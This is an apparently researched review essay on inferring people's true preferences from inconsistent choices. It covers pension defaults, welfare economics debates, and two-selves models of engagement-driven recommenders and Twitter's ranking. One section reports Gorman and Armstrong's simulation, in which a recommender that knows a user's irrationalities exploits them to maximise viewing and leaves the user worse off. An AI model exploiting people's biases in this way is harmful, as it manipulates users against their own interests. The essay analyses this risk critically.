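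The other kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of the rewards that approach the true ones. This person occasionally chooses inferior options, so the observer can infer how much they value each option from how often they choose it, as in the smoker example without temptation. The paper proves that the observer's average error shrinks to zero provided that the observer knows β, the learner's estimates improve fast enough, and no option becomes too rare. In environments with several situations, the guarantee gives less weight to situations the person seldom visits. A similar guarantee about predicted choice probabilities is still a conjecture for this kind of learner.

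These guarantees help when people lack information that experience can supply, but not when they have weak self-control, because both kinds of learner end up choosing what is best for them, apart from noise.

### Using a learned bias against the person

A system that learns someone's biases could use them to exploit that person. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that a system is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their values. To achieve its goals, a system that knows only what someone values has to offer them something they want, while one that knows only their weaknesses can exploit those. Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend learning values directly, rather than learning biases first and then inferring values from behaviour.

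They illustrate this with a simulated video service that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. Each video has five features that matter to the user's preferences and five that play on irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The user watches to the end with probability exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²), where Δ_R and Δ_p are the distances between the video and the user on the first and second sets of features. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, and doing something else is worth 0.

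A system that knows everything about the user and tries to get videos watched succeeds about 77% of the time, but gives the user an average reward of about −2.4. When a system instead recommends whatever the user would most enjoy, the user watches only 46% of the time but gets an average reward of about +3. Two other systems also try to get videos watched, but one starts out knowing only the user's preferences and the other only the user's irrationalities. The first does the user less harm initially.

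The simulation gives the argument only limited support. Preferences and irrationalities have the same effect on whether the user watches, so knowing either is equally useful to the service. Knowing irrationalities does more harm because Gorman and Armstrong assume that only preferences affect the user's reward. This assumption seems reasonable for cliffhangers, but the simulation cannot test it. The negative figure also depends on how they value the user's other activities. If watching were worth 14 − 100Δ_R², the average would be positive, though the system that recommends what the user enjoys would still do better.

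The service's goal matters more than what it knows at the start. All the systems that aim to get videos watched move towards the same reward of −2.4 as they learn from the user's behaviour, including the one that starts with no knowledge. Withholding information about biases from such a system would therefore protect the user only for a while. It could also make it harder for an assistant to help the user. An assistant that knows Alice is likely to give in at the second donut shop can suggest another route to the cafe, though the donut chain could use the same knowledge to direct her past its shop.

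## Default enrolment in pensions: relying on choices that framing does not change

All the methods so far need a model of how people err, and a wrong model can result in inferring the wrong preference. Some economists try to avoid needing such a model by deciding which of a person's choices count as evidence and drawing conclusions only from those. Pension enrolment is a useful test because the default, a small administrative detail, has a large effect on who joins.

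Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American health care and insurance firm that changed its pension default in April 1998. Before then, new employees joined the plan only if they signed up (opt-in). Afterwards, the firm enrolled them automatically, at 3% of salary, unless they opted out. Under both arrangements, the firm added 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of salary. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, reanalysed the firm's records and found that 49.1% of new employees joined under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out.

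The firm offered the same pension and hired the same kinds of people before and after April. An observer who took the employees' choices at face value would still conclude that half of them wanted a pension before April and most of them wanted one afterwards.

### Ranking only where choices agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) distinguish the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the setting that may affect what a person chooses but not which option is better for them. Examples are the default, the order of a list and the moment of choice. They rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. By this rule, an employee who would join the pension under either default is better off joining. The rule does not rank the options for an employee who would keep whichever default was set.

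The rule also works for people whose choices form a cycle. Suppose someone picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. The rule still ranks a above b and b above c, but it does not rank a against c, because the person has chosen each when the other was available. The rankings can never form a full cycle, because the person has to pick one option from the complete set, and the rule cannot rank any other option above the one they pick.

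Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without overruling some choice that the person makes. But the ranking is incomplete exactly where someone might want guidance. A firm's choice of default makes a difference only to employees who would follow it, and the rule does not rank enrolling against not enrolling for any of them. It also does not rank exercising against going home for a gym member who plans on Monday to exercise on Friday and then goes home.

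### Which choices are admissible

Applying the rule requires two judgements. One is whether a feature of the setting is an ancillary condition or part of the option itself. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes how much they enjoy each one, so the choices are not inconsistent.

Madrian and Shea concluded that some employees took the pension default as investment advice. If so, the default is not simply an ancillary condition. Employees enrolled automatically would have information that employees under opt-in lack, so the two groups would face different decisions. Goldin and Reck doubt that this explains much. They point out that employees at the firm who were outside the automatic scheme did not move their contributions to its 3% rate, though they might have done so if they had regarded that rate as advice.

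The other judgement is which choices to leave out. Leaving some out can only make the ranking more complete, since it removes possible conflicts. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices in which the person misunderstood or overlooked the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, although they know which side the traffic is on. This doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, because they overlooked the car. Evidence of such mistakes can come from a simple test of what the person knew, or from psychology and neuroscience.

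In earlier work on addiction, the same two economists argued that repeated drug use makes the brain misjudge rewards near cues associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices made near those cues and rely on commitments made elsewhere. For the smoker, that means counting only her morning decision about whether to buy a pack. We then don't have to estimate how strong her temptation is, but we have to accept the neuroscience and the judgement that this kind of malfunction disqualifies a choice.

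For ordinary impatience, Bernheim and Rangel find nothing in people's choices that shows whether to trust the earlier one or the later one, since people may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Asking people which choice to respect does not help, because they would have to answer in advance, which makes the answer another choice made at a distance from the reward.

Excluding some choices from the evidence can also favour a person's earliest self, even when the rule appears to treat earlier and later selves alike. Bernheim and Rangel consider leaving out plans that people carry out in stages, on the grounds that no single point of view lies behind them, and keeping binding plans made all at once at any date. They prove that, in a standard model of impatient saving and spending, the best plans under this rule are exactly those that look best at the very first moment.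 Later selves cannot choose what happened before them, so their choices never provide enough evidence to overrule the first self.

### Employees whom the default does not move

To apply the rule to one employee, we would need to know what that employee would do under both defaults, and the firm's records show only one. Goldin and Reck get round this by comparing groups, using four assumptions:

- the default does not change which option an employee prefers;
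- employees hired before and after the change would have responded to each default in the same way;
- anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what they choose;
- the default only pulls people towards itself, so nobody would sign up under opt-in but leave if enrolled automatically.

Suppose 40% of employees enrol when they have to opt in, and 90% stay enrolled when the firm enrols them automatically. By the fourth assumption, the 40% who opt in would also have stayed, so they choose consistently and prefer to enrol. The 10% who opt out would not have signed up either, so they prefer not to enrol. The remaining 50% follow the default.

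| Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share of employees | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrols | Stays | 40% | To enrol |
| Does not enrol | Leaves | 10% | Not to enrol |
| Does not enrol | Stays | 50% | Unknown |
| Enrols | Leaves | 0%, by assumption | Unknown |

Among the half who choose consistently, 40 out of 50 prefer to enrol, or 80%. In general, if a share Y₀ enrols under opt-in and Y₁ under opt-out, the figure is

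Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁).

We know only that between 40% and 90% of the whole population prefer to enrol. The share is 40% if everyone who follows the default would prefer not to enrol, and 90% if they would all prefer to enrol.

If the fourth assumption fails, some employees are contrarians who do the opposite of whatever the firm suggests. Suppose 5 in every 100 employees are contrarians. They are among both the 40 who sign up and the 10 who opt out, which leaves 35 consistent enrollers and 5 consistent refusers. The share of consistent employees who prefer to enrol is then 87.5%, so the 80% estimate becomes a minimum. Contrarians can make up at most 10% of employees, because only 10% opt out. If they do make up 10%, the share of all employees who prefer to enrol could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

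At the real firm, the four assumptions imply that 63.2% of employees chose consistently and that 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. What Goldin and Reck can conclude about everyone depends on what else they are willing to assume:

| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| First three only | 35.0% to 100% |
| All four | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and employees who follow the default are no keener to enrol than the rest | 49.1% to 77.7% |
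| All four, and employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences on average, whether or not they follow the default | 75.0% |
| All four, and employees of the same pay, age, sex and race differ in consistency only because some have more at stake | 69.2% |

The third row has some support in the data. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. The last two rows give a single number, but only by assuming how preferences are related to following the default. The last row, for example, assumes that employees choose actively only if the gain is worth the effort, which implies that just 56.1% of those who follow the default would prefer to enrol.

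Better data could replace some of these assumptions. Goldin and Reck suggest looking for something that makes people less likely to follow the default without changing what they want, such as a simpler form or more time to decide. Suppose a simpler form raised enrolment under opt-in from 40% to 50% and reduced it under opt-out from 90% to 80%. Consistent choosers would rise from 50% to 70% of the population, and consistent choosers who prefer to enrol would rise from 40% to 50% of the population. So half of the people who became consistent would prefer to enrol, compared with 80% of those who were consistent all along. The possible range for the share of the whole population that prefers to enrol would narrow to between 50% and 80%.

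### Mistakes that both defaults share

The third assumption lets the method treat a consistent choice as evidence about an idealised preference, but it is easy to think of cases where it is false. An employee who always finds this month's rent more pressing than retirement may stay out of the pension under both defaults. The method then records a preference not to enrol, even if staying out is a lapse of self-control. Goldin and Reck state explicitly that their method removes only the errors that changing the default reveals. It can correct for inattention to a form, but if employees are equally ignorant or impatient under both defaults, their ignorance and impatience still affect the preferences it infers.

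Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most consistent choosers preferred not to enrol, which might reflect impatience. But employees could keep the firm's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and the groups whose members tended to leave earlier were also the ones that preferred not to enrol, with an R² above 90%. Many of these employees therefore probably had a good reason to refuse. Impatience remains possible, because young and low-paid employees could be both more likely to leave and more short of cash at the end of the month.

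### The inner rational agent

A deeper objection is that people who follow the default may have no preference to recover. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them, an approach the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have studied the shell's errors in detail, but the economists assume the inner agent exists without explaining how it would arrive at complete and consistent preferences.

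Their example is Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit at a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may still be no correct way to weigh one against the other. If so, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without an error of reasoning. If we required a rational person to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner might have to invent a ranking, and it would be odd to claim that Joe had held that preference all along.

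Infante and colleagues also doubt that system 2 can be the inner agent. On the usual account, system 2 evolved later than system 1 and helps when system 1 runs into difficulty, so we have no particular reason to expect it to have a full set of preferences of its own. This is a problem for any model that treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, as Kleinberg and colleagues do for media users.

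They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Households sometimes overpay for identical energy because the tariffs are complicated, and those tariffs can be ranked objectively by price. Most choices have no such objective ranking. In one experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which figure is too high or too low.

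Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule largely avoids the objection, because they define welfare by choices and do not claim to find underlying preferences. The rule would leave Joe's cake and fruit unranked. Infante and colleagues call the basic rule "rather unhelpful" and see the exclusion of suspect choices as a form of purification. That second criticism seems fair when the exclusion depends on a theory of what the person really wants, but less so in the case of the pedestrian who looked the wrong way.

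Goldin and Reck are more vulnerable to this objection, because they assume that every employee prefers one option, including those who follow the default. If those employees resemble Joe, the estimates of 69.2% and 75.0% for the whole workforce include preferences that don't exist. The 77.7% for consistent employees would be unaffected. Goldin and Reck recognise this, and say that anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preferences worth respecting should stop at the result for consistent employees.

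### Replies

Hausman answered the criticism, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. Later defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. *The econ within or the econ above* separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be a standard of coherence that we apply to a person from outside, without assuming a hidden reasoner who already meets it. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but coherence alone does not identify Joe's preference, because he could become coherent by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit.

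The dispute continues. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that these theories can survive several objections, including the inner-rational-agent objection. Lecouteux, one of that objection's original proponents, has since turned to the values behind the methods for inferring welfare. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, find no consensus on how to make such inferences and want theorists to state the values they rely on. They warn that an economist who defines welfare in advance may override the individual's own view of what is good for them.

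An article on the LSE blog takes a middle position, treating inconsistent choices as mistaken only when there are specific grounds, such as a false belief. It argues that desires for things like health or good food are vague, so there may be several acceptable ways to trade them off, and a person may settle on different ones on different days. An employee who stayed out of the pension because they wrongly thought the firm added nothing to it would have made a mistake. If an employee understood the plan and merely went along with the form, either outcome may be acceptable by their own standards, and the firm would need some other reason to choose the default.

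## The media user with two selves: when engagement misleads

Goldin and Reck could learn about employees' preferences because one firm had used two defaults. Media platforms compare different designs all the time, but they usually judge the results by engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks or session length. Kleinberg and colleagues, who gave the potato chip example, built a mathematical model of how this can go wrong. The platform's owners in this model want users to be happy and do not try to profit at their expense, but they can observe only how long users stay.

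### A session in two phases

The user in the model sees one item after another, such as posts or videos. System 1, the impulsive self, reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. Four numbers describe the situation:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item automatically;
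- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested in more;
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is interested;
- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.

The first phase lasts until system 2 no longer wants another item. The user consumes one item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each item has a net value of v − W.

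In the second phase, system 2 would like to leave but gets the chance only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The user consumes one extra item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) items. These are worth nothing to system 2, and each costs W in lost time. Adding the two phases gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

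System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It is sophisticated in the same sense as Beth, the diner who avoided the donut shop, because it foresees how long system 1 will keep the user there. If the expected utility of a visit is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1. Two kinds of content could then produce the following sessions:

| | p | q | Items in first phase | Items in second phase | Session length | Utility |
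|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing content | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Tempting content | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

A platform that knows only the average session length can't tell the absorbing content from the tempting content. The full distribution of session lengths would help here, because 11% of sessions with the absorbing content end after one item, compared with 4% for the tempting content. But swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution unchanged. If v = 4, for example, content with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 is worth 14 per session, and content with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 is worth only 2. The platform couldn't tell which of these two it was serving, even with unlimited data on session length.

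### Why the longest sessions are worth nothing

Now suppose that q stays at 0.8 and v at 2, while the platform tries out more and more tempting content:

| p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |

Each extra item in the second phase lengthens the session and leaves the user one unit worse off. The platform's staff see only the longer sessions, which look like steady improvement. At p = 5/6, the five unwanted items cancel the benefit of the five wanted ones. Beyond that point, the user quits abruptly.

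Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length along such a path always reduces the user's utility to zero. While utility is positive, the platform can make the content slightly more tempting and lengthen the session without driving the user away.

More tempting content can also be better. Suppose v rises with p according to v = 2 + 0.8p. Utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, and engagement is a good guide up to that point. After that, utility falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.9, when sessions last nearly 14 items.

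Engagement can mislead even when users have perfect self-control (p = 0). Suppose such a user wants to learn how to fix a tap. With a concise set of videos (v = 3, q = 0.5), they watch two on average and gain 4. With a padded series (v = 1.5, q = 0.8), they watch five on average and gain only 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more tempting, or it holds system 2's interest for longer while offering less value per item.

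If no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement does little harm. For example, if p is never above 0.1, v is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best content produces sessions of five items, the bound on the lost utility is about 0.7. But the platform cannot observe p or v, so its staff do not know whether these conditions hold.

### What else a platform could measure

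Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out. The most direct is to ask users after a session how happy they are with the time they spent. Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, but a platform could use them to check whether longer sessions are better. The surveys would give different results in the two nine-item examples, because every extra item of the absorbing content adds one unit of utility, while sessions with the tempting content are worth 1 on average whatever their length. If p is greater than q, sessions beyond a certain length become worse as they get longer.

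A survey could also ask how much time people had wanted to spend. If they wanted to consume five items and consumed nine, the excess of four equals p/(1 − p), so p = 0.8. Eliminating this excess would be a poor goal, though, because someone who never opens the app has no excess.

A platform without a survey could count its users instead. People differ in W, the value of their time elsewhere. With v = 2 and q = 0.8, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens the remaining users' sessions from six items to nine, but it drives away everyone whose W is between about 1.1 and 1.7. Longer sessions are therefore a warning sign when the number of users falls or people visit less often.

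Design changes can also provide evidence. Suppose that one item in ten is a reminder to take a break, which has no value and never appeals to system 1 or satisfies system 2's interest. With the tempting content, the average session falls from 9 items to 8.1, counting the reminders, and utility rises from 1 to 1.9. With the absorbing content, the user still watches nine real items but also sits through a reminder, so utility falls from 9 to 8. If many people leave straight after a reminder, that suggests the content was keeping them there after system 2 would have stopped. Autoplay has the opposite effect because it gives system 2 fewer chances to intervene. If switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more tempting.

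Offering more choices can also make people worse off. If each of five suggested videos has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, there is a 67% chance that at least one does. In an extended version of the model, the number of suggestions that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number best for the user. There are exceptions, because users who expect to be tempted may become more selective about staying.

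All these inferences rely on assumptions about how a design affects the user. If users leave after a reminder and a designer takes this as evidence of temptation, the designer has to assume that the reminder gave control back to system 2. If it merely irritated people who were enjoying themselves, their leaving wouldn't be evidence of temptation.

### Return visits as a signal

In the model, users either visit or quit. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) consider this too crude, and in *System-2 Recommenders* they let the frequency of visits rise and fall with users' experiences. Their main idea is that useful content keeps bringing people back for a long time, while merely tempting content brings them back only briefly. They infer what people value from when they return, without using engagement during the visit. Users decide whether to return while they are away from the content, much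 as the smoker decides in the morning whether to buy a pack.

They describe visits by a Hawkes process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate of visits at any moment is

μ + Σ [α₁β₁ exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂s)],

where the sum runs over all past visits and s is the time since each one. The background rate is μ. The numbers α₁ and α₂ are how many further visits a session is expected to prompt directly through system 1 and system 2, and β₁ and β₂ are how fast the two effects fade. Each α depends on how well the content of the session matches the user's impulsive tastes or their considered ones.

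The crucial assumption is that the effect of system 1 fades faster than that of system 2. In the simulations, β₁ is usually 4 and β₂ is 1. If time is measured in days and a session has the same α for both systems, the effect of system 1 is four times as strong as that of system 2 immediately after the session. A day later, the effect of system 2 is five times as strong as that of system 1, and after two days it is about a hundred times as strong.

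Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data on visits then determine both sets of tastes. The proof uses the fact that a sum of two exponential curves with different rates can be split into its parts in only one way. The result also requires that the content vary enough to reveal how each feature affects returns, and that what the platform shows not depend on when the user visited before. A feed that changes after a user has been away for a week would violate this last condition.

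The researchers tested the method only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Errors shrank as the data increased, but remained very large for both sets of tastes when the two effects faded at the same rate. One of these tests used more than a million visits by a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits, so a platform would have to pool data from similar users, as they suggest.

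With enough data, recommendations based on the estimated system 2 tastes achieved the highest possible utility. Recommendations that weighted both sets of tastes equally, which the researchers used to represent engagement, achieved only about half that utility when the tastes conflicted even slightly.

Maximising visits is not the same as maximising utility because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a platform could get people to come back more often by making every session more tempting. The method needs the pattern of returns over time to separate the effect of temptation from that of utility. It may also undervalue something that helps people once. A video that shows someone how to fix their tap could be very useful but give them no reason to return.

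### Ratings as a signal

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. Each item has an enrichment e, its inherent value to the user, and a temptation m, its immediate appeal. Both affect choices and ratings, but with different weights:

choice score = c·e + (1 − c)·m

rating score = r·e + (1 − r)·m

The user picks the option with the highest choice score, and the options include an outside option such as going to bed. The identifying assumption is that r is greater than c, meaning that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection.

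In the simulations, typical values are c = 0.25 and r = 0.75. With those weights, some invented items would have these scores:

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Thriller | 7 | 6 | 6.25 | 6.75 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

A platform that knows the weights and both scores can solve for enrichment, which here equals 1.5 times the rating score minus 0.5 times the choice score. Ratings alone would rank the thriller above the documentary, although the documentary has more enrichment, because the thriller's rating partly reflects its appeal.

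But recommending the documentary might not help, because the user might not watch it. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD rental service, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. Suppose the user's alternative is online gambling, with an enrichment of 1 and a choice score of 5.5. If the platform offers only the documentary, the user gambles and gets an enrichment of 1. If it offers only the thriller, the user watches it and gets 7. If it offers both the thriller and the cat video, the user picks the cat video and gets 2.

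If a student's alternative is revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 3, the thriller is a bad recommendation. The documentary is better because the student will ignore it and go back to work.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the one item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the chance that the user goes elsewhere. The theorem assumes that the platform knows each item's enrichment and temptation, the user's weights and the likely alternatives. It does not show that the platform can determine these quantities from data. To estimate them, Anwar and colleagues assume that a few underlying features account for people's tastes, that the choice scores of outside options follow a normal distribution, and that surveys can reveal how enriching those options are on average.

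In initial tests with 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, the method produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate the unknown quantities. When the platform's items were generally better than the alternatives, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings because it kept people away from something worse.

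The second test used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. The data do not record which films people were offered, so the researchers simulated the recommendations and choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings (r = 1). In the example above, where it does affect them, treating ratings as pure enrichment would wrongly rank the thriller above the documentary. The researchers then treated the estimated tastes as correct and simulated 50 rounds of viewing, in which their method again did best. Because no real viewers received these recommendations, the test shows only that the method works well for simulated viewers with tastes based on real ratings, if the model of temptation is right.

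### Users who steer the algorithm

Users can also try to correct the recommendations themselves. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) studies how far ahead users must plan for the effort to be worthwhile when the algorithm maximises engagement. In one example, someone opens a music service for calm music while working. They are also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting. System 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and system 1 then determines how long the user listens.

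Shirali models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The users move first by deciding how often to accept each kind of music. The algorithm starts with an estimate of how common each type of user is and updates it after each acceptance or refusal. It then recommends whatever it predicts will produce the most listening over the session.

Suppose the calm music is worth 10 to the user each time and the singer's songs 8. Refusing the songs costs the user 8 now. If a single refusal is enough to change the recommendations, the user gains 2 on every later occasion, so it takes four more interactions to recover the loss. Counting the refusal itself, the user must care about more than five interactions. In general, if the better content is worth B and the tempting content A, the planning horizon must be longer than

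B/(B − A).

Here the horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the user's discount factor per interaction. If the songs were worth 9, the user would have to look ahead more than ten interactions, and if they were worth 5, more than two. So the user needs the most foresight when the tempting content is almost as good as the alternative, though they then lose the least by giving in. Users with a shorter horizon than required accept the songs every time, and their losses keep growing. Those with a longer one take a fixed loss at the start and get calm music from then on.

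This threshold applies when the preferences of other users make the singer's songs the default. If enough people want calm music and would refuse the songs, the algorithm recommends calm music from the start, and nobody has to refuse songs to get it. But occasional refusals may not be enough. If the songs keep people listening twice as long as calm music does, calm music produces more listening only when the user accepts the songs less than half the time.

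The burden is smaller if the user has an easy way to signal displeasure, such as an extra click. Suppose each click lowers the user's payoff by 1 and, as before, the songs hold them twice as long. The user's best strategy is then to click whenever the songs appear while still accepting them almost half the time. With this strategy, the user loses about 5 at the first step instead of 8, and the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The user can tell the algorithm what they want without giving up all the enjoyment of the songs.

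The same conflict could arise with chatbots. Shirali gives the example of a chatbot that charges for each call. An engineer wants a quick answer from it, but other users benefit from long conversations.

These theoretical results cover two kinds of content, and they assume that users know what each kind is worth to them and that the algorithm knows users' strategies. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an online experiment that found some evidence that users change their behaviour to influence later recommendations. For example, someone might skip a "guilty pleasure" song they like to avoid being offered too many similar ones. A platform that treats the skip as dislike will misjudge the person's taste but still correctly infer that they want fewer such recommendations.

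### If people return out of habit

Kleinberg and colleagues can treat return visits as evidence of utility because system 2 decides whether to open the app. If the user instead opens it out of habit or in response to a notification, they may never quit. With v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0.9, each visit lasts 14 items and has a utility of −4. System 2 would refuse to start such a session, but a user who opens the app without thinking will go through one anyway. The platform would then see long sessions and loyal users, with no fall in numbers to warn it of the problem.

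The researchers recognise part of this problem. They note that system 2 has had no chance to refuse the visit when people encounter a platform's videos embedded on another site, and they leave habit formation to future work. Agarwal and colleagues allow for impulsive returns but do not model long-term addiction, and they concede that someone may keep returning to a platform that does not serve their long-term goals. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, and they expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than engagement. That may well be true across a large group of users but wrong for those with the strongest habits.

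Their theorem does not solve this problem, because it only separates a fast effect from a slow one, and calling the slow effect utility is a normative assumption. Suppose a useful news article prompts 0.3 later visits through its usefulness, while a gossip feed prompts 0.1 through usefulness and 0.3 through habit. If the habit fades at the same slow rate as the usefulness, the method gives the gossip feed a score of 0.4 and ranks it above the news. If the habit faded at a third rate, a more complicated model might detect it as a separate effect, but somebody would still have to decide which of the three effects represented what the person wanted.

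Ratings have a similar weakness. A viewer may give the documentary a high rating because they want to be someone who enjoys documentaries. Anwar and colleagues' method would count this wish as enrichment, since it affects the rating more than the choice.

### If the impulsive self's enjoyment counts

The session model gives no value to anything the user watches after system 2 has had enough. Let g be the enjoyment that system 1 gets from each of those items. If it counts towards the person's good, the expected utility becomes

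(v − W)/(1 − q) + p(g − W)/(1 − p).

For the tempting content with p = q = 0.8, utility is 1 if g = 0, 5 if g = 1 and 9 if g = 2. When g = 2, the tempting content is as good for the user as the absorbing content. Whenever g is greater than W, making the content more tempting makes the user better off, and maximising engagement is the right policy for as long as the user keeps visiting.

The user's behaviour in the model does not depend on g. System 1 continues whenever an item appeals to it, and system 2 decides whether to visit according to its own values, so the user still quits once p passes 5/6. Session lengths, return visits and the effects of reminders would be the same whether the extra videos brought great pleasure or none. Surveys answered by system 2 would not reveal g either.

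There is a good argument for trusting system 2 to judge W, because only the forward-looking self compares another video with an hour of sleep or an evening with friends. But this does not justify setting g to zero. Someone exhausted after a night shift may laugh at four more videos than they intended to watch, and their later regret does not show that the laughter was worthless. System 2 may not even have a settled view about how to trade amusement against sleep, given Infante and colleagues' doubts about an inner rational agent.

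Even a more precise model of choice still requires this judgement. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models choice as the work of two systems. With a fixed probability, system 2 makes the choice and picks the best option. Otherwise, system 1 chooses in a biased and partly random way. If people choose like this, the model has a unique representation, in which their choices reveal system 2's ranking of the options. This is more than session length can reveal. But the ranking belongs to the part of the person that chooses consistently, and treating it as what the person really wants requires a further judgement.

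*Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper about authenticity and recommendation algorithms, returns to an argument that the economist Amartya Sen made in the 1970s. Sen held that inferring people's preferences requires information beyond their observed choices, "including introspection and discussion". Discussion would let a user say that they value some of their impulsive viewing and regret the rest, which none of the models here would allow.

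Anwar and colleagues describe their own decision as a choice of which self to serve. They suggest that platforms could let users choose at the start between recommendations for enrichment and for engagement, and they expect that the two-selves user would always choose enrichment, because the reflective self would be making the choice. That would be a good reason to offer the option. But the user's choice would not settle which self should have authority, as Bernheim and Rangel pointed out about choices made in advance. If the platform asked again at eleven at night, halfway through a run of videos, and the user answered differently, someone would still have to decide which answer to follow.

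## Twitter rankings and phone limits: two field studies

Two-selves models explain how people could come to use a service more than they would endorse, but researchers have mostly tested these models on simulated users. Two field studies measured the gap between use and endorsement in real people. In one, Twitter users said which tweets they wanted to see, and in the other, smartphone owners could limit their own future use.

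### What Twitter showed and what readers wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed. They preregistered the audit by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it.

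In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed, then showed participants both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter, and rated the author's emotions and their own. If they considered a tweet political, they also rated how partisan it was, and said whether its author was hostile to the other side and how it made them feel about each side.

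The chronological feed shows what people would see based only on the accounts they follow. Without that comparison, a feed full of angry tweets might only mean that the user follows angry people. The questions about individual tweets add detail, because a user may follow a cousin for the family photographs but not want to see the cousin's political tweets.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking minus chronological feed, in standard deviations |
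|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |

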